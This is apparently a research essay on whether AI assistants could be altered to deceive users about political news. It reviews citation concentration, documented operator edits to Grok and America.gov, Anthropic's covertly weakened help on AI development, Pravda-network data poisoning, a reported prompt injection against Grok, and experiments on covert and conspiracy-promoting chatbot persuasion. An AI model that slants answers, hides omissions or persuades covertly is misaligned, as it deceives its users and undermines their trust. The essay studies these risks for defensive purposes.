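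Carragher and Carley compared the traffic of each country's outlets with their citations by five AI systems. In the median country, citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as traffic for Grok and 2.08 times for Gemini, with Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews in between. When they grouped outlets by owner, the ratios ranged from 1.11 to 1.79. They acknowledge that some of the added concentration may be unavoidable because an AI answer cites only a few sources. The systems also tended to favour the same outlets.

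Carragher and Carley compare the effect with that of a merger. In October 2026, Paramount Skydance acquired Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. They estimate that this raised the HHI for American online news by 9.9%. The index would rise by 33.3% if all traffic from ordinary search passed through AI Overviews and readers divided their attention in proportion to the citations.

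That scenario is far from current conditions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found an Overview on only 13.7% of 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026. Carragher and Carley also say they cannot conclude that traffic will follow citations. The comparison shows that Google's choice of sources could eventually matter more than a large media merger, but it doesn't measure an existing effect.

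### State-controlled media in their own languages

Governments that own news outlets may be able to influence assistants they don't control. Carragher and Carley tested this with AI Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions, about 40% of them not in English. They looked only at cases where people asked in their country's own language and the assistant cited outlets from that country. State-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic.

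The state-controlled outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict. The commercial outlets received 61% of the citations their traffic would predict, so the gap comes from assistants citing commercial outlets less. Blocking by commercial publishers could be one cause, though Carragher and Carley did not test that.

Most of the effect came from Russia and China. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. The study's larger dataset, which uses English questions, showed no preference for state-controlled outlets. With each country weighted equally, the result from the native-language data was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports a concern about Russian and Mandarin more than a general rule about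 state media.

A Russian speaker abroad could ask an American assistant about the war in Ukraine and receive an answer drawn partly from Russian state media. The Russian government would only need to keep publishing, without pressuring the American company. Publishing is more visible than altering the assistant would be, because opponents can read the articles and object to them.

### Better sources and fewer of them

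Most of these studies found that assistants use a narrower range of sources, but their findings differ on whether the sources are better. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025, collecting results for 243 countries. Compared with ordinary results, AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to obscure ones. They also cited fewer highly credible sources and more with low credibility.

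Unlike Aral and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that the sites Overviews cited were more credible than the ordinary results on the same page. They suggest that the difference comes partly from how credibility was measured. Aral and colleagues sorted outlets into broad classes, which can group a rigorous newspaper with a partisan one, whereas Xu and colleagues used a continuous score that separates them. Aral and colleagues also drew their searches from fixed datasets, while Xu and colleagues used searches that were trending in the United States. The later study, by Xu and colleagues, is a better guide to American searches in 2026, but it doesn't show whether the same is true in the other countries that Aral and colleagues covered.

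An assistant can send readers to fewer outlets than a search engine does, but to more reliable ones. Suppose a search engine sends equal numbers of readers to ten outlets, five reliable and five unreliable. Its HHI, a measure of concentration, is 1,000, and half its readers reach a reliable outlet. If an assistant sends half its readers to each of the two best outlets, its HHI is 5,000, and all its readers reach a reliable outlet. However, a mistake at either outlet then affects half the readers instead of a tenth.

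Perplexity comes closest to this example. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, its sources were the most reliable and most concentrated of the five assistants, while Grok's were the least reliable and least concentrated. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also found that Perplexity cited fewer but more credible sources than the other assistants it tested. But *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) puts the HHI of DeepSeek's citations at about 100, which indicates that they are spread across many sites, though the figure covers every kind of website, not only news.

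When assistants cite only a few news sources, someone who wants to deceive their users has fewer newsrooms to infiltrate or mislead. But reliable newsrooms are harder to infiltrate or mislead, because they usually check what they publish. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the falsehood. A careful newspaper is unlikely to get the result of a vote wrong, but it might repeat a misleading official account of what a complicated amendment does.

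Xu and colleagues broke the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. A source's credibility had little to do with how accurately the Overviews represented it.

### Control of a company and control of a newsroom

Drawing on many outlets helps protect users against a bad newspaper, but the assistant's operator can still deceive them. If ChatGPT consulted 200 newspapers about a pension vote, OpenAI could still instruct it to leave out the result.

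Competition among assistants gives little protection against a false report in an outlet they all cite, because ten independent companies could each repeat the mistake in good faith. More independent reporting would address that risk. Competition does help against a dishonest operator, provided that people actually use an honest rival.

An assistant's operator has greater reach than a news outlet the assistant cites. Suppose that British users put 81% of their news questions to ChatGPT and that the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, as it did in IPPR's test. The Guardian would then be a source for about 47% of all answers, and other outlets cited in the same answers might contradict it. ChatGPT's operator could change all of ChatGPT's answers, which make up 81% of the total, including what users read about the Guardian's reporting.

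Companies already make changes on this scale for ordinary reasons. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answered 1% of a set of searches about Covid in 2024 and 66% of the same searches in 2025, so the change came from Google. Search Engine Land reports that visits from ChatGPT to the sites it tracked fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in one month, while visits from other assistants held steady. It says a change to the model probably caused the drop. Neither case involved deception, but both show that one company's decision can have a large effect.

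A newspaper that published a false result would do so under its own name, where rivals could see it, but an assistant can repeat it without naming the newspaper. For *AI News Audit* (2026), Bridgman and Owen asked four assistants with web search about 140 Canadian news articles. Of the answers, 52% linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini named one in 2% of its answers and ChatGPT in 54%. When they asked directly for sources, the assistants named them in 74 to 97% of answers. A reader who neither asks nor checks the links could get every answer about the pension bill from the same newspaper without knowing it.

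## Who has changed what assistants say about the news

Companies, governments and outsiders have all changed what assistants say about political subjects, or tried to. In most of the cases that can be dated, somebody noticed within hours or days. But changes that nobody noticed are not on record, so the known cases are a better guide to what is possible than to how often it happens.

### Three changes to Grok in 2025

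In February 2025, xAI's system prompt for Grok briefly included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credited the discovery to an X user called Wyatt Walls, who posted screenshots of the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI had launched the model, Grok 3, only the week before, so the line can't have affected its public answers for much longer than a week.

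This is the recorded case closest to deception by omission. Someone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation would have received an ordinary-looking answer with some of the evidence missing. Users might not have detected the instruction from the answers alone, but xAI let them see the prompt, and one of them read it. Babuschkin cited this as proof that "the system is working as it should". The discovery is at least good evidence in favor of letting users see prompts. His account also implies that a single employee could change every answer without a colleague's approval, whereas a dishonest broadcaster would need others to cooperate.

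The second change was much easier to spot. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok's account on X brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then discussed attacks on white farmers. Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

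xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It did promise a review process that employees could not bypass. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reported. In the same week Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was the cause.

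The third change came less than two months later, and this time xAI made it openly. Over the July 4 holiday weekend, the company updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI removed the instruction the following Tuesday, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, which Quiroz-Gutierrez described, dates from about the same time.

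Musk and xAI's Grok team gave different explanations for the July posts. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users. The team later said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions the company no longer meant to use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. Both factors may have contributed. If the team's account is right, someone who read only the published prompt might have missed the fault, because it lay in the software that feeds instructions to the model.

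Grok 4, which xAI released that month, also searched for Musk's posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion. The searches appeared in its reasoning traces, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. The Decoder reported that xAI said it would correct this in the model itself. An owner's opinions can evidently influence answers at the search stage, though the searches alone don't show whether anyone at the company intended this. The Decoder also reported that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, so outsiders could check the prompts but not much else.

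### Hidden limits in Claude and missing summaries at Google

The clearest case of a company deliberately hiding a change from users involved AI development, not news. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model to give weaker help, without notice, on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. For sensitive questions about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, Claude visibly switched users to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

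Researchers learned of the limits within hours because Anthropic disclosed them in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, not because they noticed worse answers. After a day of protest, Anthropic said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Without that paragraph, outsiders would have had to work out from the answers alone that Claude was limiting its help on a few requests in every ten thousand.

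Google's case is less clear, because the company may not have deliberately changed anything. In the autumn of 2025 The Verge, a technology news site, noticed that Google showed no AI Overview for a search asking whether Donald Trump had signs of dementia. Lubin reported a similar test for The Independent in *Google AI Overview appears to block results*. A search on whether Trump was in cognitive decline produced a message that no Overview was available, while the same search about Joe Biden produced a summary. In AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, the Trump question returned ten links to news reports, while the Biden question returned an AI-written answer.

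Newsweek then tried searches about four presidents and got AI summaries for Biden, Barack Obama and George W. Bush, but only ordinary results for Trump, according to AlterNet's *Google appears to block searches about Trump’s mental health*. Google denied any bias or blocking. Its spokesperson said that automatic systems decide where an AI answer would be useful, and that Google may show links instead for some topics, such as current events.

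This explanation is plausible, since a sitting president is in the news far more than former ones, and Google also withholds Overviews for some other news searches. Lubin mentions possible motives, including a $24.5 million settlement that week between Trump and YouTube, which Google owns, but a motive doesn't show that anyone gave an order. A few searches comparing the presidents revealed the difference, but only Google's internal records could show why it existed. Readers who got links instead of a summary could still open the news reports.

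### A government chatbot that stopped answering

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the US government. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. At first it told users that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, contrary to Trump's claims. The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When asked about the election again, the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions (Weissert 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, Associated Press).

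The refusals were inconsistent. The following morning, one Axios reporter couldn't get an answer on who won in 2020, while a colleague in Arkansas received the electoral vote count. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the reporter was getting factual answers again by the time Axios published its story that afternoon. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on other subjects. On the day it declined to discuss past elections, it rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

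Fortune ran a headline crediting the White House with making the chatbot stop, but the French news agency AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. Lotz quotes David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at a federal agency, who suggested some innocent explanations. The question might be close to the model's limit for "too political", so that each answer depends on chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle it differently, and America.gov can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation body, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the site's limits could also be steering answers towards what the president wants.

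The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the chatbot would not reveal its instructions. If those instructions caused the refusals, competition between Google and xAI did not protect users, because one operator controlled a service built on both companies' models. But the refusals were a poor way to deceive people, because users could see that the chatbot was avoiding the question, and Democratic politicians were already sharing screenshots of its earlier answers.

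### Rules that apply to every company

A government can change many assistants at once by writing rules for the companies that run them. China has done this openly since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. The measures require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and found that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter answers.

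The Chinese rules come closer to coordinated deception than anything xAI did, since one authority sets limits for competing companies. Someone who switches from one Chinese assistant to another may find the same information missing from both. But the rules are public, and users can tell from an open refusal that a subject is sensitive. A short answer that leaves out an event is more likely to mislead, because it looks complete. Researchers can find such omissions by comparing the answers with those of foreign models and with foreign news reports, but they might have nothing to compare against when an event is purely local and only the state has reported it.

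In the United States, Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in July 2025 that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July, had a similar aim, according to Lubin. The order applies to what the government buys and doesn't regulate what assistants tell the public, but it could still affect the public if a company found it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

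This indirect effect would be hard to measure. Companies retrain their models every few months for many reasons, so a shift in political answers after July 2025 would not show that the order caused it.

### Limits that companies place on election questions

Companies also restrict political answers on their own initiative. *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that consumer chatbots declined to give political advice before the 2026 midterms. When people reached the models through an API, the connection developers use instead of the consumer app, Grok favoured the Republicans and OpenAI's GPT favoured the Democrats, and the models disagreed in more than 90% of cases. This suggests that much of the restraint comes from the instructions and filters around the consumer product.

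The limits also failed in testing. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, the American public radio network, that chatbots were recommending candidates. NPR tested five chatbots, and four gave lists of candidates to vote for when pressed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

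These limits are not deceptive, and there are good reasons for an assistant not to tell people how to vote. But they show that companies routinely decide which political questions their assistants will answer. A rule against mentioning the result of the invented pension vote would work in much the same way as a rule against recommending candidates.

### Outsiders who write for assistants to read

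People without access to an AI company can still try to influence its assistant by publishing text for it to retrieve or learn from. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, and some researchers think they exist mainly to get their content into AI systems.

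Estimates of the Pravda network's success vary widely. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues then tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that the references appeared mostly where few reliable pages covered the subject, and that this shortage explained them better than successful manipulation did.

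Some of this difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard built its test around falsehoods that the network had already spread, and it included leading questions and requests from someone posing as a propagandist. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see these falsehoods. The lower figures are probably closer to ordinary use, though they could be too low for obscure subjects on which reliable outlets have published nothing. An outsider would therefore find it easier to change what assistants say about an obscure amendment to the pension bill than about the result of the vote.

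State media can also affect a model through its training text. Carragher and Carley cite research finding that models take a more pro-government tone in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Their own result on citations of state outlets also depended on the language of the question, so testing an assistant only in English could miss such effects. A government can influence training text without intending to affect AI, because if it has dominated its country's newspapers for decades, it has already written much of the available text.

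American partisans reach chatbot users by a similar route. Two news researchers wrote in Politico's magazine in September 2026 that leading chatbots cite partisan websites, so voters receive "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) relayed their findings. The people behind these sites may be writing mainly for human readers and reach chatbot users only by accident.

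Outsiders can sometimes influence an assistant more directly through prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, then blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). If that explanation was right, outsiders got Grok to falsely accuse its own owner, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

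### How long each change lasted

| Case | What changed, and at which step | Who noticed | How long it took | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Instruction to ignore some sources critical of Musk and Trump; system prompt | A user who read the prompt | About a week at most; xAI removed it once users complained | An employee acted without approval |
| Grok, May 2025 | Instruction to give a set response on a political topic; system prompt | X users who saw off-topic replies | Hours | "Unauthorized modification" |
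| Grok, July 2025 | New line on politically incorrect claims, and old instructions that returned; system prompt and software | X users who saw offensive posts | A few days for the new line; 16 hours for the software update | Faulty update; Musk also blamed users' prompts |
| Google, autumn 2025 | No AI summary for searches on Trump's mental health, possibly by chance; display of the answer | The Verge | Unknown | Automatic systems, not always consistent |
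| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Weaker help with AI development (not news); safeguards around the model | Readers of Anthropic's own system card | Hours; Anthropic gave way about a day after release | "Wrong tradeoff", with an apology |
| America.gov, September 2026 | Refusals in place of facts about the 2020 election; step unknown | Reporters and other users | Hours; factual answers had returned for at least one reporter a day later | The site "will continue to be updated" |
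| Chinese assistants, since 2023 | Refusals and shorter answers on Chinese politics; training and filters | Researchers who compared models | No discovery needed for the rules, which are public | Legal requirement |
| Pravda network | False claims on pages that assistants may use; retrieval and possibly training | Researchers and NewsGuard | Unknown | |
| Grok, August 2026 | Outsiders' text that Grok apparently took as instructions; the model's input | Unknown | Unknown | "Prompt-injection glitch", according to Grok |

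None of these cases involved companies secretly agreeing to leave something out, or an operator making an assistant report an invented event, such as a government winning a vote it had lost. But the three changes to Grok in 2025 show that instructions from inside one company can alter political answers for many people, and that public attention can get those instructions reversed within days. Even so, the July 2025 software update was live for 16 hours, long enough to cover the evening before an election and the opening of the polls the next morning.

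### Why the known cases were easy to find

Each discovery depended on something that made the change visible. In May and July, Grok's replies appeared publicly on X, and many were absurd or offensive. In February, a user could read the prompt. Anthropic had published a description of its own limits. At America.gov, reporters asked questions whose answers they already knew, and they could compare the replies with earlier ones. An alteration with none of these features would have been much more likely to last.

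This may also explain why xAI appears so often. The company may have changed its assistant's political answers more than others did, and Musk has said openly that he wants a political counterweight to ChatGPT. But Grok posts in public, and xAI lets people read its prompts. A rival that made the same edits to an assistant that answers only in private and has a secret prompt would look better in the table only because fewer people could see what it had done.

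Estimates of how quickly changes are discovered have the same problem. Suppose companies made ten changes, and outsiders found five within a day but still hadn't found the other five two years later. Anyone who studied the known cases would conclude that discovery takes less than a day. Statisticians call this truncation, meaning that the undiscovered cases are missing from the data and can't even be counted. "Hours or days" describes the changes that people found, and is almost no guide to how long an average change lasts.

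The same record can also fit very different numbers of hidden changes. If there were 20 crude changes, each with a 90% chance of discovery, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 5% chance, the public would learn of 18 crude changes and one subtle one on average. If there were instead 200 subtle changes, each with a 0.5% chance of discovery, the averages would be the same. Researchers would need to know how likely outsiders are to detect a subtle change to distinguish these cases, and they can't learn that from the list of discovered changes.

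### How much a subtle omission would stand out

Subtle changes are hard to detect partly because assistants make so many unintentional mistakes. Before the midterms, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI services for a nonprofit, using real voters' questions about how to vote. In October, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, and ChatGPT to one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

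In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted the answer could have missed the chance to register, which is what someone trying to keep people from voting would want. There is no sign that anyone caused this error on purpose, but a deliberate one would have looked the same.

A general survey of accuracy would need to be very large to reveal a small deliberate change among mistakes like these. If tampering raised the share of wrong answers from 13.9% to 15.9%, researchers would need about 5,000 answers from before the change and 5,000 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Even then, they would know only that accuracy had fallen, and an ordinary software update can also cause that.

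Detecting falsified answers takes far less work when researchers know what to ask. If an operator falsified nine in ten answers about the pension vote, asking about it ten times would produce about nine false answers, compared with one or two at the ordinary error rate. The difficulty is choosing the right question from the millions that users might ask. Researchers would obviously check a major vote, but perhaps nobody would think to check an amendment that affects people born in a single year.

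If a hidden change affected 0.03% of conversations, which is Anthropic's figure, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one-in-four chance of containing an affected answer. With 10,000 conversations the chance rises to 95%, but a reviewer would still have to recognise that the answer was worse than it should have been. Omissions from the news are similarly hard to recognise because every short answer leaves something out.

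The lack of known cases is still some evidence against hidden changes, because employees can talk and users sometimes extract prompts that companies keep secret. Suppose each hidden change had a 10% chance of leaking within a year. If there were 20, the chance that none would leak is only about 12%, so a year without leaks would be a good reason to doubt that there were so many. A single well-timed change might be enough for someone trying to influence an election, but it would have a 90% chance of staying hidden for the year, so the lack of leaks would be almost no evidence against it.

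A company could help measure the missing figure by making a harmless change to its own assistant, such as leaving one minor sports result out of every answer, and recording how long outsiders took to notice. Repeating this with changes of different sizes would give a rough detection rate, though people who knew about the test might look harder than usual.

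## How far a controlled source changes what people believe

An operator who altered an assistant without being caught would still have to change what its users believe. Researchers have tested how far chatbots can do this, and economists have studied places where a government controlled television or the web. Most of this research measures attitudes, such as whether people think the invented pension bill is fair, rather than factual beliefs, such as whether they think it passed. As with the research on political campaigns, evidence about attitudes may be a poor guide to deception about facts that people don't yet know.

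The studies also differ in whether people had another source that could contradict the one being tested. A participant who reads a single text and answers a survey two minutes later has no other source.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of a group to above 64% of it, and a shift of 0.034 moves them to above 51%.

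### Conversations that set out to persuade

A chatbot instructed to persuade can quickly change people's opinions on policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

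The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Of eight strategies, offering many facts and pieces of evidence was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) similarly found that participants were more likely to reverse their position when an answer contained citations, key facts and statistics. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which gives only weak support to the fear that assistants will manipulate people by giving each of them a different answer.

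Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims. One model explicitly told to fabricate information made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

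AI can change people's opinions more than skilled humans do in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, which compared frontier models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat with an AI about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

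Participants in these experiments were poor at judging the accuracy of what they were told. Whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people for their opinions again five to ten months later, most of the persuasion had worn off. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign using AI this way would therefore do best to reach people shortly before they voted.

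Conversational AI also compares well with the usual methods of open persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, survey participants are paid to sit through the conversation. An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments guarantee that participants receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

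### Eight weeks of covert argument

To measure both steps, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a working assistant with web search and a phone app (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week for eight more weeks.

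One group used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about job losses. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

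| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

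The covert effect on the combined measure of attitudes was barely statistically significant. The one-point change in support for the monthly payment was not significant, so the true change could be zero.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention UBI. The researchers then added an economic story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention, and the assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations.

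The rarity of the covert arguments can't fully explain their small effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times what Velez and colleagues found. The covert messages were also weaker, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned UBI, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

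Timing may have mattered too. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the seven days before it. The comparison is only suggestive, because participants' own behaviour determined who was in each group, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and his colleagues measured.

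Compared with people who had the unmodified assistant, the covert group rated theirs about an eighth of a point higher, on a five-point scale, for trying to persuade them and for feeling biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This is weak support for the sceptics' argument that manipulation drives customers away, because the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and their use of it did not clearly fall.

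The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an operator who subtly slips arguments about one policy into everyday conversations will probably change few minds in two months. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, so they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But effects could be larger outside the experiment, because their assistant was deliberately restrained, participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and the company behind a real assistant could also retrain the model or bias its sources.

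One point may not be the limit of what a controlled assistant could do. The assistant in the study could mention UBI only when a conversation gave it an opening, whereas someone who asks what happened in the pension vote provides that opening. The researchers also measured opinions on a policy, and did not instruct the assistant to misreport or hide an event.

Applying the 21 points from the open conversation to everyone who uses a chatbot would be an overreach, because the researchers arranged that conversation and measured its effect immediately. If the effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues observed, about three points would be left after ten months. Few people seek out such conversations. Velez and his coauthors cite Anthropic's estimate that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before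 the midterms.

### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

If people are already asking about a subject, an operator doesn't need to wait for a chance to bring it up. In an experiment reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot to learn about obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 and covenant marriage. The chatbot had a hidden liberal or conservative slant, or none. About four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, much as they would with a search engine.

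People tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party's. Democrats who used the conservative version, for example, became more favourable to the conservative topics than those who used the neutral one. The liberal version made no additional difference on the liberal topics, perhaps because the neutral chatbot had already moved people in that direction. In a second task, participants divided a city budget. After advice from the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7% and raised veterans' services by 5.5%.

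Participants who recognised the chatbot's bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that recognising bias is of limited use to someone with no other account of the subject, because they still wouldn't know what the answer had left out.

AI search summaries can influence people's attitudes even when the information they leave out is on the same page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults an imitation page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that drew on those results but mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The comparison group saw the results without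 a summary.

The one-sided summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. On a six-point scale, people who saw the summary of benefits ended about 0.77 points more favourable than people who saw the summary of harms, though both groups were shown the same 12 results. People trusted the two kinds of summary about equally. This is the clearest evidence that selection alone can shift attitudes even when competing information is in view. However, participants couldn't click on the results and answered the survey straight afterwards, so they had less opportunity to check the summary than someone using a real search engine.

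Wording and emphasis can also slant an answer that contains no errors. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 people summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968. One group read Wikipedia's summaries, and the others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

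The average was 3.47 among people who read Wikipedia, 3.57 among those who read GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 among those who read summaries with a deliberately liberal framing, and 3.36 among those who read summaries with a deliberately conservative one. The results for the deliberate framings show that an operator could shift opinion slightly with answers that would pass a fact-check.

### False claims and corrections

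The AI experiments described so far all measured attitudes. The best evidence on factual beliefs comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

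The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People whom the chatbot had misled found it no more biased than did people it had informed. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective as the retrained one in both directions.

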